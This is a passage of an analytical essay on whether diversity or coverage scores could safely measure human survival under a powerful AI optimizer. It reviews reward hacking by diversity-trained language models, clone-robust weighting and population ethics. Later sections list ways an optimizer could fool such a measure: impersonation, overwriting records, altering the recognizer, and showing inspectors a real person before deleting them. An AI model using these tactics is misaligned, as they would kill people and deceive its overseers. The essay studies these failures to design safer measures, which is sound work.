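Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the damage depends on the kind of error in the score. They write the score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error, and ask what happens to *G* at extremely high scores. If both follow bell curves and the goal varies more than the error, the goal keeps rising with the score, a case they call benign. For example, if the two are independent and the goal's variance is four times the error's, each extra point of score raises the goal by 0.8 points on average. In another of their examples, very large errors are much more common than very large values of the goal and tend to occur when the goal is low, so pushing up the score drives the goal to its minimum.

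An optimizer that can edit minds is likely to be in the second situation, because real variety among people is limited, while the optimizer can keep adding artificial differences as long as there is memory to store them.

The most ambitious recent result is a lower bound on how much a designer would have to tell a powerful AI. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, consider an agent that pursues a fixed goal about outcomes. They assume that optimizing an arbitrary goal usually ends much worse than doing nothing useful. To stay above a chosen safety threshold, the goal must contain at least

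(1/*p*) × *D*

bits of information about what the designer wants. Here *p* is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, averaged over the ways the world might be. *D* reflects how far the safety threshold lies above the result of optimizing an arbitrary goal. On a scale where the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary goal yields 0.01, *D* is about 2.3 bits. If *p* is one in a billion, the designer has to convey at least 2.3 billion bits. The bound grows with 1/*p* because the designer can't know in advance which good outcomes will be possible, and so has to identify a great many.

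The formula for a diversity index fits on one line, so nearly all of that information would have to come from the similarity measure. However, the theorem assumes that the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of another. Marklund and colleagues relax this assumption by grouping similar outcomes and argue that the bound would still be very large, but they leave a fuller treatment to later work. They also prove that even with very little information, some goal does better than inaction if the optimization is weak enough.

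It is difficult to choose how weakly to optimize. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) argues that nobody can tell in advance when further optimization will start to do harm. Even a small error in the objective can be enough. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that gets a small reward for a useful intermediate step. The agent earns more by staying at that step than by pursuing the real goal, so it never moves on.

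### Early experiments with variety as a reward

Computer scientists have used reinforcement learning to train software to maximize diversity, and their work gives some evidence of how easily such scores can be gamed. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward.

In skill discovery, the program is rewarded only for behaving in distinguishable ways. One version, *Diversity Is All You Need* (2018), gives the program a random label at the start of each attempt, and a second program tries to guess the label from the first one's behavior. The first program earns a reward when the guess is correct. Simulated bodies trained this way learned to run and do flips without any reward for either. But the program can earn the maximum reward as soon as its behaviors are distinguishable, and later researchers found that it often learned only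 slightly different poses.

Other experiments rewarded an agent for encountering things it could not predict, to encourage it to explore. In 2018 researchers put a television in a virtual maze and let the agent change the channel to a random picture. The agent could never learn to predict the next picture, so changing the channel kept earning it rewards, and it took much longer to learn to reach the end of the maze. This became known as the noisy TV problem.

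### Language models trained for varied answers

Training a language model only for quality tends to make its answers more alike. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried to counter this by multiplying a quality score by a diversity score. They trained models on 10,000 prompts, with several answers to each, and compared two measures of diversity. One was the share of an answer's four-word sequences that appeared in none of the other answers. The other came from a classifier trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing.

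On competition mathematics, the model often raised its diversity score on the four-word measure by writing in other languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was. Its answers were correct 22.5% of the time, compared with 23.4% after training for correctness alone and 26.9% with the classifier.

Training with the classifier kept answers varied. On open-ended prompts, a model with eight billion parameters gave an average of 5.3 different answers before training and 2.1 after training for quality alone. It gave 5.5 when trained with the classifier and 3.6 when trained with the four-word measure. This comparison is biased toward the classifier, because a similar classifier with the same human labels was used to count the different answers. The mathematics results are more independent. With 128 attempts at each problem, the model trained with the classifier found a correct answer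 61.0% of the time, compared with 53.4% after training for correctness alone.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, tested measures closer to the ones proposed for survivors. They asked each model 100 times to recommend a city to visit. After training for quality alone, the model chose Tokyo 97 times. When the reward was the average distance between answers, two American cities, New Orleans and Asheville, made up 85 of the 100 answers. Two distant clusters are enough to make the average distance large. This matters for Leinster and Cobbold's index, which at order 2 depends only on average similarity.

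A third version rewarded the volume that the answers' embeddings span, which is close to zero if any two answers are nearly the same. That model named 11 cities, but three of them still made up 86 of the answers. The variety of recommendations, measured by the Hill number of order 2, rose only from 2.6 to 3.4.

The volume measure could also be gamed. When the quality reward checked only the final answer to a math problem, the model gave the correct answer and then added irrelevant text, such as a question about powers of five. Chen and colleagues tried giving diversity credit only to the extent that an answer resembled the prompt. The model then solved a problem about Bobby's lunch breaks and invented another about Bobby's dog. The padding stopped only when a separate model judged the quality of the whole response.

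Their tests also show that a measure can fail suddenly, after a smaller change gave no warning. Chen and colleagues weakened a limit on how strongly training favors diversity. When they halved the limit's strength, the share of distinct four-word sequences rose from 0.69 to 0.83 and average quality rose slightly, from 6.56 to 6.72. When they reduced it to a tenth of its original strength, the share reached 0.96 but quality fell to 3.44.

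A score can also rise while another sign of variety gets worse. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models talked to one another and earned rewards for moving away from what any of them had said. Measured diversity of meaning increased substantially, but the models soon introduced almost no new words, while models without this training kept adding them.

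More recent methods try to prevent such exploits. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) warns that irrelevant, malformed or needlessly long answers can score well when only diversity is rewarded, so it penalizes excessive length and answers in the wrong language. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives diversity credit only to correct answers, and *GARDO* (2025) gives it only to high-quality images. All three rely on a separate judgement of quality. A survival measure would also need a separate judgement, because diversity can't determine which minds ought to count.

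### England's biodiversity units

Biodiversity has also become a legal target. Since 2024, nearly all new developments in England have had to increase biodiversity by 10% and maintain the gain for 30 years. Developers show the gain in units of habitat, without counting the animals and plants that live there. The National Audit Office's *Implementing statutory biodiversity net gain* (2024) describes habitat as the government's proxy for biodiversity. A habitat's value depends on its type, size and condition, according to the Royal Society's *Ecological implications of nature offset markets in England*.

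Six councils adopted the requirement before it became national law. CIEEM's *New Study Assesses the Impacts of Biodiversity Net Gain in England* summarizes a study of a year's planning applications in those councils, which found a 34% reduction in the area of non-urban habitat. Developers generally compensated by promising smaller areas of better habitat. The formula allows this exchange, even though the existing habitat is lost at once and the better habitat may take years to develop or never appear.

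Such promises may not be kept. Chapman, Tait and Postlethwaite's *Lost Nature* (2025) examined whether housing developers had installed the ecological features that their planning permissions legally required. In some cases only about half were there, according to the University of Oxford's *Property developers installing as few as half of promised ecological features*. That finding concerns planning conditions in general, not units claimed under the new scheme, but the scheme has similar weaknesses. The National Audit Office's *Risks to the long term effectiveness of new biodiversity net gain scheme* lists risks to enforcement and gaps in the government's information. Holder's *'Full of holes'* reports that the environmental coalition Wildlife and Countryside Link found the scheme had supported nature recovery on only a fraction of the expected land.

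None of this shows that developers deliberately exploited the formula, and the earliest 30-year commitments run until 2054. The more immediate problem is that developers get building permission based on a forecast. Even if they deliver every unit, the number of units doesn't show whether wildlife has returned, and the University of Oxford's *Building for nature* (2025) calls for monitoring species as well. Similarly, an optimizer could earn credit for stored people by promising to wake them.

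### An optimizer that can edit minds

The language models in these experiments were weak optimizers compared with an AI that could keep or replace a population. They had 1 billion to 70 billion parameters and limited training, and they could change only their own answers. Some of them still found ways to exploit the reward, and Chen and colleagues' first repair also failed. A survival measure would therefore be at risk even from an optimizer that doesn't understand why its strategy works.

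A serious measure of survivors might also be harder to game than these failures suggest. It would be much more sophisticated than counting four-word sequences, which nobody would propose as a way to tell people apart. Text takes almost no effort to produce, whereas creating or editing a mind might take a lot. The classifier's good results show that a better measure can withstand at least moderate optimization pressure.

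However, that classifier relied on judgements about whether two answers mean the same thing, which people can make by reading them. Nobody has comparable labels for whether two minds differ enough to count as two survivors. An optimizer that could edit minds might also change the judgement of the people who supplied such labels.

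## Can the measure be made resistant to gaming?

Most of these scores reward things an optimizer can manufacture, such as extra minds or extra differences. One defence is to give all copies of a mind, taken together, the weight of a single member. Another is to give credit only for resemblance to people who were alive on a fixed date. It may also help to keep the score out of the optimizer's goal and use it only as a limit or a warning.

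### Clones in elections

Voting theorists have worked on the problem of copies since the 1980s. *Independence of Clones as a Criterion for Voting Rules* (Tideman, 1987) opens with an election from Tideman's childhood. He was running for class treasurer against Michelle, so he nominated her best friend, Charlotte. He won with 13 votes to Michelle's 12 and Charlotte's 11. If Charlotte's voters all preferred Michelle to him, Michelle would have won 23 to 13 without Charlotte on the ballot.

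Later versions of *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describe a 2020 Florida State Senate election in which someone nominated an Alex Rodríguez to split the vote of the incumbent, José Javier Rodríguez. The scheme worked, but a similar attempt against Yulia Tymoshenko in Ukraine's 2019 presidential election did not change the result.

Tideman calls a group of candidates clones if no voter ranks an outsider between them or level with any of them. A voting rule is independent of clones if removing a clone never changes whether the group wins or which outsider wins. Instant runoff voting is independent of clones. It repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each voter's next choice. An eliminated clone's votes go to the other clones, so the last one left has the same support as if it had been the only clone running.

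Cloning a candidate can also help the original. Under the Borda count, a candidate earns a point for every rival that a voter ranks lower, so a clone whom everybody ranks just below the original gives the original an extra point from every voter. Diversity measures also have both faults. In the copying case, the same people are alive, but the headcount doubles and the Hill number of order 2 falls sharply.

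Exact clones are rare in large elections, because some voters always have unusual preferences. Delemazure (2026), in *Independence of Approximate Clones*, measures how close two candidates are to being clones by the share of voters who don't rank them next to each other, or by how many places apart voters rank them on average. With four or more candidates, none of the three best-known clone-proof rules stays clone-proof if the clones are even slightly inexact. The rules did better in data from Scottish local elections, small deliberating juries and figure skating competitions, where the closer two candidates were to being clones, the less often removing one changed the winner. This is reassuring for ordinary elections, but an optimizer would look for the cases where removing a near-clone still changes the winner.

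### Near-copies in human feedback

Developers face the same problem when they train language models on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and an algorithm turns their choices into a reward function, which gives each answer a score. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that near-copies among the answers can distort the standard algorithm's scores.

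The standard algorithm ranks answers in the same order as their average win rates, much like the Borda count. Suppose people prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 70% of the time and B to C 95% of the time. B has the highest average win rate, 67.5% compared with 65% for A. Now suppose these preferences stay the same, but the data also include a near-copy of A, which wins half of its comparisons with A. B's average falls to 58.3% and A's to 60%, so A ranks first.

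As a remedy, Procaccia and colleagues weight each answer by the share of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data. In their example, the possible answers fill a square with sides of length 1, and the data contain the answers at three of its corners.

| Answer | Weight with three answers | Weight after adding a near-copy |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.375 | 0.340 |
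| (1, 0) | 0.250 | 0.240 |
| (1, 1) | 0.375 | 0.025 |
| (0.9, 1), the near-copy | – | 0.395 |

The last two answers together have a weight of 0.42, slightly more than the original had alone, and the other two lose little weight. Procaccia and colleagues prove that, with these weights, the change a near-copy makes to the learned scores can be made as small as desired by making the copy close enough to the original. The proof assumes that each person gives similar scores to similar answers and that the data reflect people's true rates of preference. It covers one near-copy at a time, and how close the copy must be can depend on which answers are already in the data, so it doesn't directly limit the effect of a million copies.

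They also tested the method on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing three types of people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. When they added near-copies, the standard algorithm's top-scoring topic switched from romance to art, while the weighted algorithm's scores barely moved. The test used a single prompt, and Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is in practice. They also prove that when people disagree, no algorithm, weighted or not, can always recover the population's average scores from pairwise choices alone, even with unlimited data and only two people.

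### Weights that neighbors share

In the table, the near-copy takes almost all of the original's weight. Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, criticize these weights for treating close neighbors so differently. Their own method starts with a set of members and the distance between every two of them, and gives each member a share of a total weight of 1. They want the shares to satisfy five conditions:

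- **Positivity:** every member has some weight.
- **Symmetry:** members have equal weight if they could trade places without changing any distances.
- **Continuity:** slight changes to the members change the weights only slightly.
- **Clone fairness:** near-copies have nearly equal weight.
- **Locality:** a new near-copy takes weight only from members close to it, apart from an effect that disappears as the copy approaches the original.

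A simpler rule, that a group of near-copies always shares exactly what one of them would have had, conflicts with the other conditions. With a stranger and three forks of another person, the stranger should get half of the weight. If the forks are all equally far apart, each should get a sixth. But if two of them separated much more recently than the third, those two count as one fork relative to the third, so the third gets a quarter and the other two get an eighth each. The three forks can be arbitrarily close together in both cases, so clone fairness fails.

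Berriaud and Wattenhofer's construction satisfies all five conditions in ordinary Euclidean space. It places a ball of fixed radius around each member. Where balls overlap, the shared volume is split equally among their members. A member's weight is its share of the total volume the balls cover.

Suppose three minds lie on a line, with an original at 0, a near-copy at 0.2 and a stranger at 10. If the radius is 1, each ball is an interval extending 1 unit either side of its mind. The intervals around the original and the copy overlap between −0.8 and 1, and the three intervals together cover 4.2 units.

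| Mind | Votes from unshared points | Votes from shared points | Total | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.262 |
| Near-copy | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.262 |
| Stranger | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0.476 |

Without the copy, the original and the stranger would have 0.5 each. The copy reduces the stranger's 0.5 by only 0.024, and a million copies between 0 and 0.2 would reduce it by no more, because their intervals cover the same range.

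### Beyond Euclidean space

The ball method needs a space in which volume behaves the same everywhere and in every direction. Distances between minds, which might come from questionnaires or compressed files, may not fit into such a space. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) extends the approach to any distances. Its intended application is social media, where an influence campaign can use AI to post thousands of rewordings of one claim.

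The method links every two members whose distance is at most some threshold. Each member also counts as linked to itself, and members with exactly the same links form a class. The simplest version splits the weight equally among the classes, then equally among the members of each class. Each member's final weight is its average over all thresholds up to a chosen maximum.

With the same three minds and a maximum threshold of 1, nothing is linked at thresholds below 0.2, so each mind gets a third of the weight. From 0.2 upwards, the original and the copy form one class that gets half of the weight, and the stranger gets the other half. The stranger's average weight is 0.2 × ⅓ + 0.8 × ½ = 0.467, and the other two get 0.267 each. These weights are close to those from the ball method.

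Berriaud and colleagues prove a limit on the total weight that a cluster of near-copies can gain, however many there are. But the limit grows with the square of the number of original members, so for a million people it is uninformative unless the copies differ by less than about a trillionth of the maximum threshold. A direct calculation shows, though, that copies of one person can take at most about 1% of the total weight if no two of them differ by more than 1% of the maximum threshold and all strangers are further apart than that threshold. Even so, 1% is 10,000 times the share of an ordinary member of a population of a million.

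The defence also depends on the distances. An attacker can place copies just beyond the maximum threshold, where the method treats them as independent. The method also discounts real agreement if the distances can't distinguish it from copying. In Berriaud and colleagues' simulation, 20 near-copies of one post would have made up almost half of a feed under equal weighting. The method cut them to about the share of a few independent posts, but it also discounted six similar posts that represented independent users. Both papers leave the choice of distances to others, so an optimizer that can distort the distances can still distort the weights.

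### A total that never falls

The weights also have a more basic limitation as a measure of survival, because they always add up to 1. In the sample case, each survivor's weight rises from a millionth to a thousandth when the other 999,000 people die, and the total stays the same. Clone-robust weights can determine how much each survivor's vote or opinion should count, but they don't show how many people have died.

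The ball method does produce one number that could resist gaming, which is the total volume that the balls cover. No death can increase this volume, and exact copies add nothing to it. In the example, the inexact copy raises it from 4 to 4.2, and the stranger's death would lower it from 4.2 to 2.2.

However, near-copies can add a lot of volume when each mind is represented by a long list of numbers. If the original covers a ball of radius *r* in *n* dimensions, copies within a distance *δ* of it can expand the covered region almost to a ball of radius *r* + *δ*, which multiplies the volume by up to (1 + *δ*/*r*)ⁿ. With 384 numbers per mind and copies that differ from the original by at most 1% of the radius, enough copies could make one person count as up to 46 people. Minds designed to be far from everyone else would raise the volume even faster, because each would add a whole ball.

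### Coverage of a reference population

Designed minds stop being useful if the score ignores variety in general and asks only how much remains of particular people. This requires a reference population, which is a list of everyone alive on a fixed date. The coverage of the list is the average, over everyone on it, of their similarity to the closest living mind. For *N* people on the list,

*C* = (1/*N*) Σᵢ maxⱼ *Z*ᵢⱼ,

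where *i* runs over the list, *j* runs over the living minds, and *Z*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between them.

Procaccia and colleagues show that their weighted algorithm behaves as if it had data on every possible answer, with the nearest available answer used in place of each missing one. Coverage likewise uses the nearest survivor in place of each missing person, but it considers only people who actually existed.

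Suppose that any two different people have a similarity of 0.01. In the copying case, everyone on the list is alive and has a similarity of 1 to themselves, so coverage stays at 100%. In the sample case, 1,000 people score 1 and the other 999,000 score 0.01, which gives

(1,000 + 999,000 × 0.01)/1,000,000 ≈ 1.1%.

In the scrambled-copies case, one person scores 1 or slightly less and everyone else scores about 0.01, so coverage is about 1%. Leinster and Cobbold's index, with the same similarity, fell by only 9% in the sample case.

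More generally, if a share *a* of the list is alive and every two different people have similarity *s*, then

*C* = *a* + *s*(1 − *a*).

As *s* goes to zero, coverage becomes the share of listed people who are still alive. The table shows how the result depends on *s*.

| Case | *s* = 0 | *s* = 0.01 | *s* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Sample | 0.1% | 1.1% | 50% |
| Majority, with separate lives | 20% | 20.8% | 60% |
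| Majority, with identical members | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Scrambled copies | 0.0001% | 1.0% | 50% |

Killing someone can't raise coverage, because removing a living mind can only leave the closest match the same or make it worse. For the same reason, creating a mind can't lower coverage. Coverage also has no ceiling like the one on Leinster and Cobbold's index, and when similarities are equal, the first death lowers coverage as much as the millionth.

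The problem with counting strangers as quite similar is that a single survivor keeps half of the score, as the column for *s* = 0.5 shows. Uneven similarities also make it worthwhile to choose survivors carefully. For example, if speakers of the same language had a similarity of 0.5, one survivor per language would keep coverage at about 50%.

### Composite minds

Differences that bring a mind no closer to anyone on the list don't raise coverage, but scrambled copies can still raise it a little by chance. Suppose noise gives each copy a random similarity to a given dead person, with an average of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.001. The best of a million independent copies would typically lie almost five standard deviations above the average, at about 0.015. Since coverage uses the best match for each person, it would rise from 1% to about 1.5%.

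An optimizer could do far better on purpose. Suppose each mind is a list of numbers, similarity is the cosine of the angle between two lists, and any two people have a similarity of 0.01. If the optimizer scales every list to the same magnitude and averages them, the composite has a similarity of √0.01, or 0.1, to every person. This one composite would keep coverage at 10%, the same as if about 9% of the listed people had survived, even though it might not be a working mind.

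Counting any similarity below a cutoff, say 0.5, as zero prevents strangers and composites from adding to the score. Similarity above the cutoff should still be graded. If every match above 0.9 counted as perfect, an optimizer could remove up to a tenth of everyone's mind without affecting the score.

### When one mind stands in for many

Coverage misses the majority case if members of a type count as identical. The 200,000 survivors include both types, so everyone on the list still has a perfect match. Even one survivor of each type would keep the score at 100%.

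One repair is to let each living mind stand in for only one person on the list, with the pairs chosen to maximize the total. The 200,000 survivors can then account for only 200,000 people, so coverage falls to 20%. The copying case still scores 100%. The scrambled copies still score about 1% without a cutoff, because one copy matches its original and each of the others is paired with a stranger and scores 0.01.

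The killer can evade this rule by making 800,000 copies of the survivors. Each copy counts as a perfect match for one of the dead, so coverage returns to 100%. The only protections are a similarity measure detailed enough to distinguish the victims from one another and a rule that a copy can count only for the person it was copied from.

### Change, forks and people born later

A fixed list also needs a reference to compare people with. If the reference is a record of each mind on the starting date, people lose similarity simply by living. At Landauer's rate of two bits per second, someone who started with a billion bits of memories would add about 420 million in ten years. If they forgot nothing, the old memories would then make up 70% of the total, and a measure that counts this share would score them at 0.70. A file of the same mind that nobody had run since the starting date would score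 1. Children would lose similarity fastest, and coverage would reward an optimizer for keeping everyone exactly as they were.

The alternative is to accept anyone who grew continuously out of the listed person, however much they have changed. This removes the reward for keeping people unchanged, but the score then relies on records of who became whom, as phylogenetic diversity does.

Coverage also fails to protect forks. If a listed person forks and the two forks live apart for forty years, either one is enough to cover the original, so deleting the other does not reduce coverage. The measure tracks whether the person on the list lives on in some form, and it does not count the second life that began later.

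People born after the starting date have the same problem. Their deaths lower coverage only to the extent that they resemble people on the list, and an optimizer might prevent births to keep resources for people on the list. Coverage would also decline without any catastrophe. Suppose people live exactly 80 years and the list is spread evenly over all ages. Half the people on the list would be dead after 40 years and all of them after 80, even if humanity were flourishing.

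Adding newborns to the list would protect them, but it would also let an optimizer raise the average by creating new minds. If only 1,000 of a million listed people survived and the optimizer created 999 million new minds and got them onto the list, 99.9% of those listed would be alive. Keeping a separate list for each year of birth would prevent later arrivals from offsetting earlier deaths. Someone would still have to decide which new minds belong on a list, and the earliest lists would still empty as the people on them died of old age.

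### A floor beside a headcount

Coverage could serve as a floor instead of a quantity to maximize. The optimizer would then gain nothing from pushing the score to extremes where it becomes meaningless. But if it has other uses for its resources, it will still try to meet the floor using as few of them as possible, as the AI in the opening example did with its floor on headcount. If the floor is 99% coverage of eight billion people and the measure assigns strangers zero similarity, 80 million people can die without breaching it.

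Natural deaths make the floor on coverage difficult to set. If people live 80 years and ages are evenly spread, 1.25% of the people on the list die each year, so coverage would fall below 99% within ten months. The floor would have to decline at the expected death rate. Otherwise the optimizer might upload everyone, with or without their consent, to keep coverage from falling.

The measure has to meet fewer requirements if it is used as an alarm. People would compare the figures with the deaths they expected and investigate any sudden gap. For this purpose, coverage and a headcount of running minds complement each other. The table assumes a similarity of 0.01 between strangers and treats members of a type as identical in the majority case.

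| Case | Change in headcount | Coverage afterwards | Which figure shows the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | +100% | 100% | neither, as nobody has died |
| Sample | −99.9% | 1.1% | both |
| Majority | −80% | 100% | headcount |
| Scrambled copies | none | 1.0% | coverage |

The headcount and coverage figures have to stay separate, because combining them would let a gain in one offset a loss in the other. Two million copies of one person would score 200% on headcount and 1% on coverage, which average to just over 100%. If the figures were multiplied instead, 100 million copies would bring the product back to its starting value. A rule that triggers a warning when either figure falls too far doesn't allow this kind of offsetting.

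Headcount and coverage together still fail to detect killing combined with copying. If the killer in the majority case replaces the 800,000 victims with copies of survivors of the same type, both figures return to their original values. Anyone relying on these two figures would need similarity numbers under which the victims count as distinct individuals.

### What an optimizer could still do

Coverage gives little reward for random noise, small samples of real people, or designed minds that resemble nobody, if it is used with a cutoff and a headcount. A stored copy of a listed person would still score as a perfect match, so the rule has to specify how much of the time each mind must run.

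The most direct attack that remains is impersonation. Coverage relies on a recognizer, the procedure that decides how closely a living mind matches a person on the list. An optimizer could save resources by building imitations that pass the recognizer's checks but lack everything else. If the recognizer used a survey, for example, a simulation built from an interview, like those of Park and colleagues, might pass as the person. Secret questions would help only as long as the optimizer couldn't learn them or extract the answers from the victim beforehand.

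The optimizer could also leave the minds alone and tamper with the records:

- If it deletes the names of the dead, the 1,000 survivors of the sample case make up the whole list and coverage returns to 100%.
- If it overwrites everyone's reference record with that of one survivor, that survivor becomes a perfect match for everyone.
- If it alters the recognizer so that every comparison returns 1, it needs only one living mind.

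Independent copies of the list, controlled by people the optimizer cannot reach or influence, would make the first two harder. They would not protect the recognizer, which has to examine minds that the optimizer may be hosting on its own computers. Such an optimizer could show the recognizer a real person during each inspection and delete the person afterwards.

Even an honest and accurate recognizer needs a test of identity to decide whether an upload, a distant fork or a heavily edited mind still counts as the person on the list. A lenient test lets the optimizer replace people with simplified versions, but a strict one counts people as dead when they have merely changed, which may give the optimizer a reason to prevent change. Legislators or engineers might choose the test in advance, but a persuasive optimizer could argue for whichever test was easiest to satisfy.

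## Is it fair to count ordinary people for less?

A diversity-weighted measure might be unfair even if no optimizer could game it. If people count for less the more they resemble others, an ordinary person's death lowers the score by less than an eccentric's. Suppose that, given who is already safe, rescuing one very unusual person would add 1 to the score, and rescuing each of three typical people would add 0.3. A rescuer who must choose between the one and the three, and who follows the score, saves the unusual person and lets the other three die, because together they would add only 0.9.

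Counting ordinary people for less conflicts with the widely held belief that people have equal moral status. On that belief, killing someone dull or obnoxious is as wrong as killing someone clever or likable, and rescuers shouldn't choose between people on such grounds. How closely someone resembles other people seems an even worse ground, because it depends on who else happens to be alive. A typical person also loses as much by dying as an unusual person does.

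Livermore (2024) argues in *Valuing Diversity* that a world with more varied experiences is better, other things being equal, but he admits that this may clash with equal respect. In his example, a scarce medicine can save either the members of a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, homogeneous group. If variety has value, that is a reason to save the small group.

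Livermore asks whether people would agree to such a rule before they knew who they would be. They might well want insurance against being poor or ill, but they would have little reason to insure themselves against having rare experiences, since people with rare experiences can be rich and powerful. Members of a small culture who face discrimination have a claim to help because they are badly off, and their rarity doesn't strengthen that claim. Livermore accepts that equal respect may matter enough to decide the medicine case.

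### Weirdos and normies

MacAskill acknowledges a similar problem in the Saturation View, on which similar lives add less and less value. Forethought's draft says that if the theory counted whole lives, it would favor benefiting "weirdos", whose lives are very unusual, over "normies", whose lives resemble many others. It could do so even if the normies were worse off and stood to gain more.

A commenter called Vitalik raised a related worry about inequality. In a world where a billion people have equally good and very similar lives, the theory might favor giving any extra resources to one person who could become a wealthy tycoon, because nobody yet lives like that. MacAskill agrees that this can happen in his replies to comments on Forethought's draft. But the money would have to change the kind of life the tycoon leads, because higher welfare alone doesn't make a life a different type.

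He avoids the preference for weirdos by counting experiences instead of lives. An eccentric's headaches and breakfasts are much like anyone else's, and ordinary people have some unusual moments. Suppose a common experience counts half as much as a rare one, and rare experiences make up 1% of an ordinary life and 10% of an unusual one. If the experiences are otherwise equally good, the unusual life is worth about 9% more than the ordinary one. If whole lives were counted instead, the unusual life could be worth twice as much.

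This has the drawback that a vast population whose joys and sufferings almost cancel out could be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. MacAskill doesn't find that conclusion repugnant, and he is commissioning research into what most people think.

The reply is much less useful for a measure of survivors. If the units are experiences and saturation sets in early, a death barely lowers the score as long as other people still have the same kinds of experience. The 1,000 survivors in the sample case would still fall in love, grieve and tell jokes, so the score might hardly fall. Like heterozygosity, such a score would miss the combinations that make up a person. If saturation sets in late, as MacAskill prefers, the score falls steeply, but copies then count almost in full.

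A measure of survivors can instead discount only near-copies, by counting any similarity below a cutoff as zero. Suppose an ordinary person's closest living match has a similarity of 0.6 and an eccentric's has 0.1. Without a cutoff, the ordinary person's death lowers coverage less than half as much as the eccentric's, because the losses are proportional to 0.4 and 0.9. With a cutoff of 0.7, the two deaths lower coverage equally. To treat everyone alive today equally, the cutoff would have to be higher than the similarity between any two of them, including identical twins who grew up together, so only forks of the same person would lose weight.

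### Eleven copies or ten strangers

Equal status is harder to apply to forks. In the forum case of choosing between rescuing eleven identical people and ten different ones, a headcount favors the eleven. The Saturation View also favors the eleven, because it counts the first few copies as worth nearly as much as the original. Leinster and Cobbold's index and Weitzman's function both favor the ten.

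The eleven don't have to be identical to score lower than the ten; a modest resemblance is enough to outweigh the additional life. Suppose the ten have nothing in common with one another, and every two of the eleven have the same similarity. Leinster and Cobbold's index scores the ten higher if that similarity exceeds 0.01. If one person is worth 1 and distance is 1 minus similarity, Weitzman's function scores the ten higher above 0.1.

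The reader who proposed the case in the comments on *Population ethics and the value of variety* doesn't think the eleven are like a single person who lives the same life eleven times with amnesia in between, because that person would object to the amnesia and the repetition, and the eleven have no such complaint. Another participant thinks that eleven copies who never diverge are more like one person with especially intense experiences, but that eleven people who are only superficially similar shouldn't be discounted at all. This second view fits a high cutoff better than a gradual discount for everyone.

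Another reply is that identical people might value themselves less. If there were 100 of them and one different person, they might prefer to save the different one. A rescuer could ask them and respect that preference. But following a score that assumes this preference would impose the sacrifice even on copies who want to live.

### Priority for groups

Diversity can also be valued at the level of groups. Group prioritarianism, a theory proposed in 2024, uses this idea to explain why digital minds should not replace humanity even if they would be far happier.

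The theory is a response to a simple argument for replacement. Suppose the resources that support one happy person could support ten digital minds, each with 100 times as much welfare. Replacing the person with them would produce a thousand times as much welfare and raise the average. Ordinary prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worse off, would still favor the replacement. If each individual's welfare counts by its square root, a person with a welfare of 1 contributes 1, while the ten digital minds contribute 10 × √100 = 100. By all three measures, the world gets better each time the exchange is repeated, until no humans are left.

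Group prioritarianism applies the diminishing weight to each group's total welfare. If *W*ₕ is the total for humans and *W*ₛ the total for digital minds, the value of the world is

*g*(*W*ₕ) + *g*(*W*ₛ),

where *g* rises ever more slowly. Once digital minds have a great deal of welfare, a little more for humans can be worth more than a lot more for them.

Suppose *g* is the square root, humans get *x* percent of all resources, digital minds get *y* percent, and digital minds are 1,000 times as efficient as humans at turning resources into welfare. The best division maximizes √*x* + √(1,000*y*). At the maximum, shifting a tiny amount of resources either way gains nothing, so *y* = 1,000*x*. Since the shares add up to 100, humans get 100/1,001 percent, or about 0.1%. If digital minds were 10,000 times as efficient, humans would get about 0.01%.

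With a logarithm instead of a square root, the efficiency of digital minds doesn't affect which division is best. Since ln(1,000*y*) = ln 1,000 + ln *y*, the efficiency adds the same constant to the score of every division, and the best division is half each. Even the smaller shares would far exceed what *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates is needed to preserve the Earth.

However, the theory protects humanity by giving individuals unequal weight. The table compares people with equal welfare in groups of different sizes.

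| Value of a group with total welfare *W* | Best share for humans | Weight of a person in a group of 10,000, relative to one in a group of a million |
|---|---|---|
| *W* | 0% | 1 |
| √*W* | 0.1% | 10 |
| ln *W* | 50% | 100 |

With the logarithm, killing half of a group of ten is as bad as killing half of a group of eight billion. The theory is therefore a good argument against replacing humanity, but a poor guide to choosing which people to rescue.

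### Who draws the groups

The theory's proponent also points out that the measure can reward oppression. Suppose all of humanity is one group with a total welfare of 1,000, and *g* is the square root, so the group's value is about 31.6. If someone oppresses bald people very slightly, so that they become a separate group with half the population, each group has a total welfare of about 500 and the combined value rises to 44.7. Bald people would have to lose about 83% of their welfare before the value fell back to 31.6.

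If every individual counts as a separate group, the theory becomes ordinary prioritarianism. If humans and digital minds form a single group, it becomes a standard theory of total welfare. Both extremes favor replacing humanity, so the theory's main conclusion depends on how someone draws the groups.

The first part of the proponent's reply is a rule that populations made up of different groups can't be ranked against each other. Under this rule, creating a group of bald people doesn't make the world better, but creating one through oppression doesn't make it worse either. A world with only humans also can't be compared with one that contains both humans and digital minds. If each digital mind formed its own new group, replacing humanity with digital minds wouldn't count as worse. The proponent considers this case moot, because society would have to treat each mind in a completely different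 way for it to count as a separate group.

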